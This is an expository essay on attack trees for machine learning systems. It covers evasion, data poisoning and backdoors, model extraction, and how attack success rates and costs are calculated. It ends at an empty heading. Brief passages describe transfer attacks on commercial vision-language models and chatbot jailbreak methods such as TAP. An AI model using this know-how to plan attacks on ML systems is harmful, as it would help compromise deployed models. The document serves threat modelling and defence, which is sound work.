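# Attack trees and attack-defense trees for machine learning systems

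## Attack trees and three attacks on machine learning

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could attack a system. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below break it into subgoals and steps. Security engineers draw these trees to see which routes lead to the goal, which route is cheapest, and where a countermeasure would help most. A tree that includes the countermeasures is an attack-defense tree. The method was developed around locks, passwords and encryption, where a step usually works or fails outright. Attacks on machine learning systems, however, may work only on some inputs, only to some degree, or only after several tries.

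The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Attack Trees* (1999), presented the method to a wide audience in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. It was a little older than the article. Schneier had applied for a patent on it in December 1996, and engineers at Bell Laboratories had drawn very similar "threat trees" before that. The example in the article is a safe. In outline, most of its tree looks like this:

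- Open the safe (root, OR)
  - Pick the lock (leaf)
  - Cut the safe open (leaf)
  - Install the safe badly, so that it opens easily later (leaf)
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down (leaf)
    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Bribe the owner (leaf)
      - Threaten the owner (leaf)
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen in on a conversation (leaf)
        - Get the owner to say the combination during it (leaf)

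The root is the attacker's overall goal. An OR node is a goal that any one of its children achieves, so a burglar who cuts the safe open does not need the combination. An AND node is a goal that requires all of its children. For example, a burglar can learn the combination by eavesdropping only if he listens in and the owner says the numbers aloud. A leaf is a step that the analyst does not break down further. The analyst must judge where to stop, since a locksmith could split "pick the lock" into smaller steps.

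The analyst assigns values to the leaves and uses them to calculate a value for each node up to the root. Schneier began simply, marking each leaf "possible" or "impossible". With the values he invented, the only two possible attacks were cutting the safe open and bribing the owner, and picking the lock was impossible. He then gave the leaves dollar costs, so that the root showed the cost of the cheapest attack, and noted that a node could also carry the probability that an attack succeeds. All these values depend on the attacker. Organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, whereas bored graduate students will seldom resort to bribery or blackmail.

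Attack trees are now common in industry and research, and several companies sell software for them, but their users still disagree about what a node stands for. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, found nodes in published trees that name actions, events, states of affairs and even objects, such as "Database". This ambiguity does little harm in a tree about breaking into a safe, because "pick the lock" covers both the burglar's action and its result. But the action and its result are separate in an attack on a machine learning model, since an attacker can easily submit an altered image without knowing whether the model will misclassify it.

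Some other trees are easy to confuse with attack trees. A fault tree has the same AND and OR gates, but its leaves are component failures and it needs no adversary. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) dates fault trees to the 1960s at Bell Labs. A decision tree is itself a machine learning model, in which each internal node tests a feature of the input and each leaf gives a prediction. Some automated methods for attacking chatbots also have "tree of attacks" in their name, including TAP, one of the methods tested in *The Great Pretender* (2026). The branches of their trees are candidate prompts that a language model writes and tries out, not subgoals that an analyst lays out in advance.

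### Classifiers and what an attacker can see

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It may sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into kinds of road sign. Its developers do not write the rules by hand. In supervised learning, the usual method, they collect examples $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and run a training algorithm, which adjusts the model's internal numbers $w$ (its parameters, or weights) to make the total error on the examples small:

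$$\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for example $i$, and the loss $L$ measures how far that prediction is from the label. After testing, the developers deploy the model, and users send it queries. Each query is an input, and the model returns a label, sometimes with a confidence score. Many companies charge for each query and keep the model secret.

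The attacker's knowledge matters here as much as a burglar's tools do with a safe. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers. In gray-box attacks, which lie in between, the attacker might know the model's design but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption that researchers make mainly to find out how badly a system could fare against the worst possible adversary. Black-box access is closer to what an ordinary customer has.

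Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks a model that recognises animals knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels. The attacker can use this knowledge to train or download a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target. The attacker has white-box access to the surrogate, prepares the attack on it and then tries the attack on the target. The attack often works on the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

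That technique works against some of the best-known commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available image models to make slightly altered images, then showed them to production systems that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. They did not know those systems' internals, and they deliberately used an old and basic method. When they tried to make a system mistake one person for another or to get explicit images past a filter, 22% to 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the system and the task.

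### Evasion, data poisoning and model extraction

In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Biggio and Roli trace the idea to 2004, when studies of spam filters showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a simple filter while leaving the email readable. Similar results for neural networks that classify images followed about ten years later. The alteration always has to preserve something about the input. A picture should still look the same to a person, and malicious software should still run. Some attackers need one particular wrong answer, while others accept any wrong answer, which is easier to achieve. The method can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers looked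 through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or changes some of the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The model may become worse at everything or fail only on a few inputs that the attacker has chosen. In a backdoor attack, it behaves normally until an input contains a certain pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and then gives the attacker's answer. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and later inputs. A backdoor is therefore an AND node in an attack tree, with "plant the pattern in the training data" and "present the pattern to the deployed model" as its children. Somebody else carries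 out the training run between these two steps, which makes poisoning hard to mount, but attackers have tried it on systems that keep learning from incoming data. Around 2016, they sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

In model extraction, an attacker builds a copy of a model by querying it. The attacker sends inputs, records the labels or scores that come back, and trains a new model on those pairs. (NIST's definition is wider and includes, for example, reading a model's parameters from the electromagnetic emissions of its hardware.) Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) surveyed more than 100 papers on attacks and defences in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* and found that most of the work on attacks concerns copies of this kind. An attacker may want a copy that gives correct answers (accuracy) or one that agrees with the target even where the target is wrong (fidelity).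 The copy has commercial value because it saves the attacker the cost of collecting data and training. It can also serve as the surrogate for an evasion attack, so model extraction can be the root of one attack tree and a subgoal in another.

### Attack success rate

Vassilev and colleagues observe that the machine learning algorithms in wide use come without the security proofs that exist for some cryptography. Estimates of how well an attack works therefore come mostly from experiments, and experimenters usually report an attack success rate:

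$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{trials that met the success criterion}}{\text{all trials}}$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, similarly define attack success rate as the share of attacks judged successful. They argue that published rates often do not support the comparisons people draw from them. Studies can differ in which attacks they count and how they judge success.

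The success criterion is the stated condition an attack must meet to count as successful. For evasion, it can be as simple as a wrong label. Other effects come in degrees, so the criterion needs a threshold. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) tests language-model systems that analyse databases. It counts an attack meant to waste their resources as successful if the attack uses more than five times the computing time, or more than five times the text, of a harmless request. A threshold of three or ten could give a different success rate for the same runs. Zhang and colleagues require both that the model's response serve the attacker's purpose and that the person looking on notice nothing odd.

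Researchers have just as much choice in what they count as a trial. *DARTS* (2018) reports tests in which a car drove past altered road signs with a camera running. Its success rate counts only video frames in which the system detected a sign, and is the share of those frames that the system assigned to the attacker's chosen class. A single drive thus yields many trials, and a rate of 50% could mean that the car misread the sign for half of the approach. Research on jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse, uses other conventions. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a common one, in which a harmful request counts as a success if any of several responses to it passes. The rate is then a share of requests, and it tends to rise with the number of attempts. *The Great Pretender* instead applies a test that grows stricter with more evaluations,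 to screen out prompts that passed once by luck, and its rate can fall sharply as the number of evaluations goes from one to ten.

Results also depend heavily on the target. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) took published attacks that hide road signs from cameras and tested them on four commercial car models. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one machine learning model to another. On the commercial cars, the overall rate was 6.67%. Of the 30 combinations of sign, attack method, surrogate model and car, 28 showed no effect. Since two out of 30 is 6.67%, the other two must have worked every time, which matches the paper's report of complete success in some cases. The average therefore describes none of the 30 combinations, and an attacker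 could count on success only with the right car and the right sign.

In Schneier's attack trees, a leaf such as "pick the lock" can carry the label "possible", a price, or the odds that a burglar of a given skill will succeed. The meaning of each is fairly clear, and the burglar knows at once whether the lock has opened. A success rate for an attack on a machine learning model can be harder to interpret. Suppose a test report gives an altered-image attack a 30% success rate. This could mean that three in ten altered images work every time, so an attacker who can test images beforehand needs only to find one that works. It could also mean that every image works on about three tries in ten, or that the attack defeats three in ten of the systems on the market and is useless against the rest. Schneier's tree has room for a probability on the leaf, but the reported 30% is not enough to determine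 which number, if any, belongs there.

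## Decomposing a goal and computing cost and probability

After assigning a number to every leaf, an analyst has to combine the numbers in a way that depends on exactly what the tree means. Schneier explained his trees by example, and *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) later defined them formally. Much of the later work on calculating with attack trees builds on that definition.

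### A tree as a set of attacks

Mauw and Oostdijk treat a tree as a compact way of writing down a set of attacks. An attack is a collection of leaves that together achieve the root goal. One of their examples, a tree for getting a free lunch, has several layers of subgoals but contains only six attacks, one of which is to order a meal and leave through the bathroom window. The subgoals in between do not appear in the attacks. They regard these subgoals as left over from the way the analyst approached the problem.

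Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, define the node types as follows. Suppose the attacker carries out a set of leaves $A$, and let $f(v,A)$ be 1 if this achieves node $v$ and 0 if it does not. Then:

- for a leaf, $f(v,A)=1$ exactly when $v$ is in $A$;
- for an OR node, $f(v,A)=1$ exactly when $f(u,A)=1$ for at least one child $u$;
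- for an AND node, $f(v,A)=1$ exactly when $f(u,A)=1$ for every child $u$.

The attack succeeds if $f$ is 1 at the root, and it is minimal if dropping any leaf would make it fail. In one of their examples, a thief can learn a PIN by stealing a notebook, or by both intercepting transactions and breaking weak encryption. Stealing the notebook is a minimal attack, and so is the combination of the other two steps. Doing all three also succeeds but is not minimal, because a thief with the notebook does not need the other two steps. The minimal attacks are enough to describe the whole tree, because in this model an extra step never makes a successful attack fail. This is a simplification, since an attacker who adds thousands of queries to a plan may well attract attention.

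Trees that look different can contain the same attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk give two rules for redrawing a tree without changing its meaning. One merges an AND node into an AND node above it. The other replaces "$a$ and either $b$ or $c$" with "either $a$ and $b$, or $a$ and $c$". They prove that two trees contain the same attacks exactly when these rules, used in either direction, can turn one tree into the other.

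None of this accounts for the order of steps. A SAND node ("sequential AND") requires all of its children in a fixed order. Analysts had used such nodes informally for years before *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) defined them formally. In the paper's example, an intruder wants an administrator's rights on a file server. The intruder can gain an ordinary user's rights and then exploit a flaw that raises them, which is a SAND node, or exploit flaws in two parts of the login system in either order, which is an AND node. The paper represents each attack as a small graph, with ordered steps in series and unordered steps in parallel.

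Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues require the attacker to finish every leaf below one child of a SAND node before starting any leaf below the next. This is sometimes too strict. Suppose the first child is "copy the model" and the second is an AND node made up of "write the malware" and "adapt it to the copy". The attacker then can't write the malware before copying the model, although nothing prevents this in practice. They acknowledge the problem and leave a more flexible ordering to future work.

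The backdoor attack, described earlier as an AND node, is, strictly speaking, a SAND node, because the attacker must plant the pattern before the training run and present it afterward.

### Dividing by property, life-cycle stage or technique

These definitions do not specify how the analyst should break up the root goal, and for a machine learning system there are at least three sensible ways to do it.

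One way to decompose a goal is to ask which property of the system the attacker violates. *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues, 2024) organises threats by confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy. With a malware classifier, an attacker might steal a copy of the model (confidentiality), get a malicious file labelled harmless (integrity), make the service unusable (availability) or find out whose files are in the training data (privacy). Hoseini and colleagues combine the tree with a risk analysis, and they consider rating the risk at each node one of the most important steps in finding an attack's overall risk. Their approach also includes describing the system's architecture and identifying its assets under different operating conditions.

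STRIDE, a checklist that software engineers have used for many years, also groups threats by type of violation. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) contains 15 ready-made trees for STRIDE. Almost all their nodes are OR nodes, so they serve mainly as structured checklists.

*Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) examines threats to systems that use machine learning to detect signs of an attack in network traffic. It uses a simplified attack tree for threats that exploit weaknesses in the learning algorithms, then applies STRIDE to the flow of data through the system to find further technical threats. Together, the two models list 46 possible threats. Alatwi's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and Detection of Adversarial Attacks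 in ML-based NIDS* (2024), has a chapter on the same subject with a separate assessment for each model.

The combination is useful because an attacker need not use machine learning. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) points out that these systems run on ordinary computers and cloud services and are open to traditional attacks on software and networks. An intruder might take the model file from a server instead of reconstructing the model from its answers. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* applies STRIDE to a healthcare system to cover both kinds of threat early in development.

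An analyst can also decompose a goal by the stages of the system's life cycle. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* lists input data, training, inference (the use of the trained model) and monitoring as the phases that attacks target. *STRIDE AI* lists 13 stages, from requirements analysis to decommissioning, and calls the list "an activity repertoire, not a flowchart". Developers may return to data collection after deployment, so the stages should not automatically become the children of a SAND node. Each stage can then be divided further. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) notes that an attacker who poisons data during collection can falsify it at the source or in storage, which would be an OR node.

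Finally, the analyst can divide attacks by technique, with evasion, data poisoning and model extraction as the main branches. The same attack on a malware classifier then has a place in each of the three trees:

| Attack | Property violated | Life-cycle stage | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a malicious file so that it passes | Integrity | Inference | Evasion |
| Slip mislabelled files into the training data | Integrity or availability | Data collection | Data poisoning |
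| Copy the model by querying it, then sell the copy | Confidentiality | Inference | Model extraction |
| Copy the model, then use the copy to prepare a malicious file | Integrity | Inference | Model extraction, then evasion |

If the three trees contain the same attacks, they give the same cheapest attack, because Mauw and Oostdijk showed that redrawing a tree by their rules does not change a value of this kind. The choice of tree still matters in practice, because an analyst working through life-cycle stages may think of tampering with stored data, while one who starts from techniques may forget it. If the root is an OR node over all four properties, its minimum cost is the cost of the cheapest violation, which may be the one the owner minds least. Calculating a separate value for each property is usually more informative.

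### Attribute domains

An attribute is a quantity, such as cost, that the analyst attaches to nodes. Calculating with it requires an attribute domain $(V, \triangledown, \vartriangle)$, which consists of a set $V$ of possible values, an operation $\triangledown$ for OR nodes and another, $\vartriangle$, for AND nodes. As in Schneier's trees, the analyst calculates values from the leaves upward.

For minimum cost, the operations are $\min$ and $+$. The attacker chooses the cheapest child of an OR node but has to pay for every child of an AND node. Several other attributes work the same way:

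| Attribute | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | smallest value | sum |
| Skill needed for the easiest attack | smallest value | largest value |
| Time of the fastest attack, one step at a time | smallest value | sum |
| Time of the fastest attack, steps in parallel | smallest value | largest value |
| Probability of the likeliest single attack | largest value | product |

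Skill doesn't add up across steps as cost does, because a burglar who is good enough for the hardest step is good enough for the others too. Time is the only attribute in the table for which order matters. If steps below an AND node can run in parallel, a SAND node needs its own operation, which adds its children's times.

Mauw and Oostdijk require the operations to ignore the order and grouping of the children. They also require the AND operation to distribute over the OR operation:

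$$x \vartriangle (y \triangledown z) = (x \vartriangle y) \triangledown (x \vartriangle z)$$

Costs meet this condition. If one step costs 2,000 and the attacker can follow it with a step costing either 500 or 900, then $2{,}000 + \min(500, 900)$ and $\min(2{,}500, 2{,}900)$ both equal 2,500. The equation is the algebraic form of the redrawing rule that splits up a choice. It guarantees that the upward pass gives the same answer as listing every attack and comparing them.

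An upward pass through the tree can take much less work than listing every minimal attack. For example, a tree whose root is an AND node with ten OR nodes below it, each with two leaves, has 31 nodes but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal attacks. The upward pass visits each node once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

Some plausible attributes do not meet the condition. Mauw and Oostdijk give the example of the cost of defending against every attack, which an analyst would compute by adding the children's costs at OR nodes and taking the minimum at AND nodes. Two trees that represent the same attacks can then have different total costs.

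The probability in the table is that of the likeliest single attack, for an attacker who picks one minimal attack and needs every step of it to work. But an attacker may try several branches of an OR node and needs only one of them to succeed. Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (2008), criticised an earlier method for ignoring this possibility. If the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another, the rules for children with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are:

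$$p_{\text{AND}} = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k \qquad\qquad p_{\text{OR}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

The OR rule multiplies the chances that each branch fails and subtracts the result from 1. The AND and OR rules for probability do not form a distributive attribute domain. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues explain that the probability of success depends on all successful attacks, including those that are not minimal, and on the chance that the remaining steps fail. An upward pass still gives the correct probability if the steps are independent and no step appears twice.

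Practitioners often use coarser rules. *Security Risk Assessment with Attack Trees* (Jakšić, Herzner and Siddhartha, 2020) rates likelihoods from "very low" (0) to "very high" (3) and gives each AND or SAND node the lowest rating among its children. This rule is easy to apply and needs no precise estimates, but it makes long attacks look more likely to succeed than they are. Five independent steps with a probability of 0.7 each have a joint probability of 0.17, but their minimum is 0.7.

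### A worked example

Suppose an attacker wants to get a malicious file past a classifier. The root counts as achieved if the classifier labels the file harmless and the file still does its damage. The numbers in this tree are invented:

- Get a malicious file past the classifier (OR)
  - Path A: prepare the file offline (AND)
    - Copy the model (cost 2,000, probability 0.6)
    - Prepare the file on the copy (cost 500, probability 0.7)
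  - Path B: query the live model until a version of the file passes (cost 800, probability 0.3)

The 0.7 is the chance that the file gets past the live model if the attacker has a good copy. The next section discusses what such probabilities refer to.

Path A costs $2{,}000 + 500 = 2{,}500$ and succeeds with probability $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. Path B costs 800 and succeeds with probability 0.3. An attacker who commits to both pays 3,300. If the two paths are independent, at least one works with probability

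$$1 - (1 - 0.42)(1 - 0.3) = 1 - 0.58 \times 0.7 = 0.594$$

The minimum cost at the root is therefore 800, and the likeliest single attack has a probability of 0.42. It would be a mistake to read these together as "800 buys a 42% chance", because the cost comes from path B and the probability from path A. The analyst has to keep the cost and probability of each plan together. With three leaves there are only eight possible plans:

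| Steps the attacker pays for | Cost | Probability of success |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare | 500 | 0 |
| Query | 800 | 0.3 |
| Query and prepare | 1,300 | 0.3 |
| Copy | 2,000 | 0 |
| Copy and prepare | 2,500 | 0.42 |
| Copy and query | 2,800 | 0.3 |
| All three | 3,300 | 0.594 |

Some of these plans cost more than another plan without being more likely to succeed. For example, copying the model and querying, without preparing a file on the copy, costs 2,800 and works no more often than querying alone. Removing such plans leaves four: do nothing, path B, path A, and both paths. These form the Pareto front, the set of plans for which no alternative is better on one attribute without being worse on another. In the drawing, stars mark the front and circles mark the other plans.

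```
probability
0.6 |                                *
0.5 |
0.4 |                        *
0.3 |       *    o              o
0.2 |
0.1 |
0.0 *----o--------------o---------------
    0       1,000     2,000     3,000   cost
```

The front shows how an attacker's best chance of success changes with budget, which a single number at the root cannot show. An attacker with a budget of 2,000 can do no better than path B, and raising the budget to 2,500 increases the chance of success by 12 percentage points. A defender can use the front to find how much an attacker must spend to have a better than even chance.

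An attack tree program might not show all of these points. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues can calculate a Pareto front for several attributes in one upward pass, keeping a set of value pairs at each node and discarding those that are worse in both respects. But their front contains only minimal attacks, so in this example it would include path A and path B but not the plan of trying both, which is the most likely to succeed. Their rule for the probability of an attack also multiplies the probabilities of all its steps. For the three steps together that gives $0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.126$, the chance that every step works, although the attacker needs only one path to work. Anyone using such a tool should check whether the probability it reports is the chance that every step works or the chance that at least one path does.

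The attacker's preferred point on the front depends on how much success is worth. Jürgenson and Willemson assume that a rational attacker maximises the expected gain minus the expected expenses, which include penalties such as fines. In their example, the attacker needs step C and either A or B. Each step has a probability of 0.8 and expected expenses of 1,100, and success is worth 10,000. Carrying out A and C gives an expected profit of $0.64 \times 10{,}000 - 2{,}200 = 4{,}200$. Adding B as a fallback raises the probability of success to 0.768 and the expected profit to $0.768 \times 10{,}000 - 3{,}300 = 4{,}380$, so a rational attacker would include it.

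In the malicious-file example, with no penalties, path B becomes profitable once success is worth more than about 2,670. If success is worth more than about 8,500, trying both paths is more profitable than trying path B alone. Path A alone is never the most profitable plan, although it lies on the Pareto front.

*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) allows mixed strategies, in which the attacker picks a plan at random with chosen probabilities, and compares plans by expected cost. Suppose the attacker tries both paths with probability 0.68 and only path B otherwise. The expected cost is 2,500, the same as for path A, but the probability of success is about 0.50 instead of 0.42. With mixed strategies, the Pareto front consists of straight lines connecting the best plans, and path A lies below it.

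These figures assume that the attacker pays for every step in the plan, even after one of them has made the rest unnecessary or useless. Jürgenson and Willemson note that this is not always realistic. An attacker could try path B first, copy the model only if that fails, and prepare the file only if the copy is good. The probability of success is still 0.594, but the expected cost falls from 3,300 to

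$$800 + 0.7 \times (2{,}000 + 0.6 \times 500) = 2{,}410$$

The attacker still needs a budget of 3,300 to cover the worst case. The calculation becomes further complicated when the attacker makes repeated attempts or when the outcome of one step changes the probability that another succeeds. A later section covers both cases.

### Shared steps

The upward pass described so far assumes that each step appears only once in the tree. This is often false for attacks on machine learning systems, because an attacker can use a copy of the model for several purposes.

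Suppose the attacker needs both to get a malicious file past the classifier and to make the classifier flag a competitor's harmless program. Each goal requires the copied model, which costs 2,000, and a further 500 of work. The upward pass gives each goal a cost of 2,500 and adds the two to get 5,000. But the attacker needs only one copy, so the true cost is $2{,}000 + 500 + 500 = 3{,}000$.

The upward pass also gets probabilities wrong. Suppose copying the model works with probability 0.6 and each piece of work then succeeds with probability 0.7. The upward pass gives $0.42 \times 0.42 = 0.18$ for achieving both goals, but the true probability is $0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.29$, because one successful copy serves both. If the attacker needs only one of the two goals, the upward pass gives 0.66, which is too high. The true probability is $0.6 \times (1 - 0.3^2) = 0.55$, because neither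 goal can be achieved if the copying fails.

The 5,000 would be correct if the attacker had to copy the model twice. Mauw and Oostdijk read a shared node this way. They define an attack as a multiset, a collection in which the same step can occur several times, and a node with two parents stands for a step that the attacker performs twice. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues define an attack as an ordinary set, so each step occurs at most once. The tree does not show which reading is right, so the analyst has to decide for each shared step whether its result is reusable. A bribe may buy only one favour, whereas the attacker can reuse a copied model, at least until the owner replaces the original.

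Subtracting duplicates from the sum works for the example above, but it can fail when the attacker also has a choice of routes. Whether the copy is worth paying for at one goal then depends on how the attacker reaches the other. Suppose each goal can also be reached by a route that costs 2,200 and does not need the copy. At each goal, the upward pass keeps this route because it is cheaper than the 2,500 route, so the total is 4,400. The cheapest plan is still to copy the model once and pay 3,000 for both goals. The upward pass misses this plan because it discards the copy at both goals before it reaches the root, which leaves no duplicate to subtract.

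When a tree has many shared steps and many choices, the best choice at one node can depend on the choices made at others. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding a successful attack with the fewest steps is NP-hard for trees with shared steps, even if they contain only AND and OR nodes. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof shows that a fast method for finding these attacks would also solve satisfiability, a standard hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Checking every set of leaves always works, but a tree with 30 leaves has more than a billion sets.

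Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that the ordinary upward pass is correct for some attributes even when steps are shared. One is the skill needed for the easiest attack, which is computed using only minimums and maximums, so counting a value twice does not change the result. The same holds for the time of the fastest attack if all steps can run in parallel.

For cost and for the likeliest single attack, they first convert the tree into a binary decision diagram. This is a chart of yes-or-no questions, one for each leaf, in a fixed order: does the attacker carry out this step? Each path through the chart ends in success or failure, and the program merges parts of the chart that are identical. It then works backward from the ends. At a question about leaf $a$, with cost $\alpha(a)$, the minimum cost is

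$$\text{cost} = \min\big(\text{cost if no},\ \text{cost if yes} + \alpha(a)\big)$$

In the example with two goals and two routes to each, the chart can begin with "copy the model?" If the attacker doesn't copy it, they must take the other route to both goals, at a cost of 4,400. If they do, copying costs 2,000 and each goal costs another 500, for a total of $2{,}000 + 2 \times 500 = 3{,}000$. The method correctly gives 3,000 as the minimum because it accounts for the shared step once, for the whole tree, before selecting a route to either goal.

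However, the diagram's size grows exponentially with the number of leaves in the worst case. Its size also depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is NP-hard, although there are good rules of thumb. In practice the diagrams are often small. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) uses them to compare the costs of attackers and defenders, and tests its methods on randomly generated trees with up to 325 nodes.

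Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also reduce the work by dividing the tree into modules. A module is a part of the tree connected to the rest only through its top node. The program can calculate a module's value separately, then replace the module with a single leaf. If only two branches of a large tree use the copied model, the program needs the slower method only for the part that contains them. In a tree without shared steps, every intermediate node is a module, so the procedure becomes the simple upward pass.

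Trees with both shared steps and SAND nodes are even harder to analyze, because a binary decision diagram does not record the order in which steps happen. Order does not affect minimum cost, so the analyst can replace each SAND node with an AND node when computing it. Order does affect attack time, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left finding an efficient general method for computing it as an open problem.

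## What it means for a statistical attack to succeed

The calculations so far rest on a function that equals 1 if the attacker achieves a node and 0 otherwise. This suggests a simple argument against using attack trees for machine learning:

1. Each node of an attack tree is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the burglar has opened the lock".
2. The outcome of an attack on a learned model is a rate or a degree. For example, an altered image fools the model 30% of the time, or poisoned data lowers its accuracy by four percentage points.
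3. The nodes of an attack tree therefore cannot describe attacks on learned models.

The conclusion does not follow, although both premises are partly true and the second points to a real difficulty with outcomes that come in degrees.

### Nodes, rates and degrees

The first premise is true of the statement at a node but not of the values that the analyst attaches to it. In *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012) treat the truth of the statement as an attribute called satisfiability, which can only be 0 or 1. Probability is another attribute of the same node and can take any value from 0 to 1. A probability of 0.3 at "the lock is open" means there is a 30% chance that the lock is open, not that the lock is 30% open.

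When an attack's chance of success is a frequency, it describes a type of event, such as "a car of this make misreads the altered sign". Every individual event, such as one car misreading the sign on a Tuesday morning, belongs to many types, each with its own frequency, so the analyst has to state which type the number describes. Oliveira and colleagues argue that all probabilities belong only to types of event and never to individual events, because individual events have already happened. This seems too strict, because an analyst can hold a degree of belief about a single future event.

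The second premise treats rates and degrees as the same. A rate summarises many trials, each of which succeeded or failed. If 30 of 100 altered images fooled a classifier, "the classifier mislabels the image" was true in 30 trials and false in 70. An attack tree can handle this, just as it can handle a burglar who can open three locks in ten. A degree describes the outcome of a single trial. One poisoned training run might lower accuracy by 4.2 points, but it has neither succeeded nor failed until somebody chooses a threshold.

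The same number can be a rate for one node and a degree for another. Suppose an attacker's copy of a model agrees with the original on 87% of inputs. That figure is a rate for a node about a single input, because the two models either agree on that input or they don't. It is a degree for a node about the whole copy, and the analyst must decide whether 87% is good enough. Evasion nodes usually concern single inputs, while nodes for model extraction and data poisoning usually concern whole models and so need thresholds.

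### Success criteria in ordinary attack trees

Analysts in other fields besides machine learning also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Mantel and Probst (2019), in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, point out that the standard formal definitions specify which sets or sequences of steps make up an attack, but do not connect those steps to the goal written at the root. If the root is labeled "steal money from the cash machine", such a definition counts it as achieved once the attacker has carried out the steps at the right leaves, whether or not any money has been stolen.

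To make the connection, they consider a run, which is a sequence of everything that happens in and around the system, and ask whether a given attack achieves a given goal in that run. They find three matters that the analyst has to settle:

- Purity: may other actions come between the steps of the attack? The options are any actions, any except the attacker's own, or none.
- Persistence: is it enough to achieve the goal at some moment, or must it stay achieved from then on?
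- Causality: when must the goal hold? The options are at any time, after the first step of the attack, after the last step, or immediately after the last step.

These choices allow $3 \times 2 \times 4 = 24$ success criteria, no two of which are equivalent. Each option suits some attacks. A thief who steals a fortune and later spends it has still succeeded, so it is enough to have had the money at some point. A spy who steals a master key may need to keep knowing it even after the owner changes it.

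A loose criterion can give absurd results. In one of their examples, the attack consists of entering a bank, drawing a pistol, taking a million dollars and leaving. In the run, Eva enters the bank, leaves, draws her pistol and puts it away. She then goes back in, takes out a million-dollar loan and leaves with the money. All four steps of the robbery occur in the right order, so a criterion that allows any other actions in between would count this as a successful robbery.

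Mantel and Probst also tried to identify the criteria behind five earlier papers on generating or refining attack trees. This was much harder than they expected, and in some cases they could not determine every option. None of the five required the goal to stay achieved.

All three choices matter for attacks on learned models. Persistence determines whether a car must misread a road sign in one video frame or throughout its approach. Purity matters if the owner may retrain the model after the attacker copies it but before the attacker uses the copy. Mantel and Probst give a similar example, in which a system replaces a cryptographic key the attacker has just learned.

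The options that Mantel and Probst define concern only the order of events, so meeting one does not establish that the attack caused the wrong label. An image that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway meets even the strictest option, because its label is wrong immediately after the attack. Suppose a classifier mislabels 8% of the test images before anyone alters them and 30% afterward. The success rate is 30% if a wrong label is enough. If the classifier must also have labelled the original image correctly, the rate is between 22% and 30%, depending on how far the two sets of errors overlap. Mantel and Probst note that one could define options that depend less on timing. For evasion, the natural choice is to compare the classifier's output for the altered input with its output for the unaltered input.

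Mantel and Probst set aside how likely each run is. Separating the success criterion from probability also answers the argument from true-or-false nodes, because the criterion determines whether a node is true in one run, and the probability describes how often it is true across many runs.

### Five meanings of "probability 0.3"

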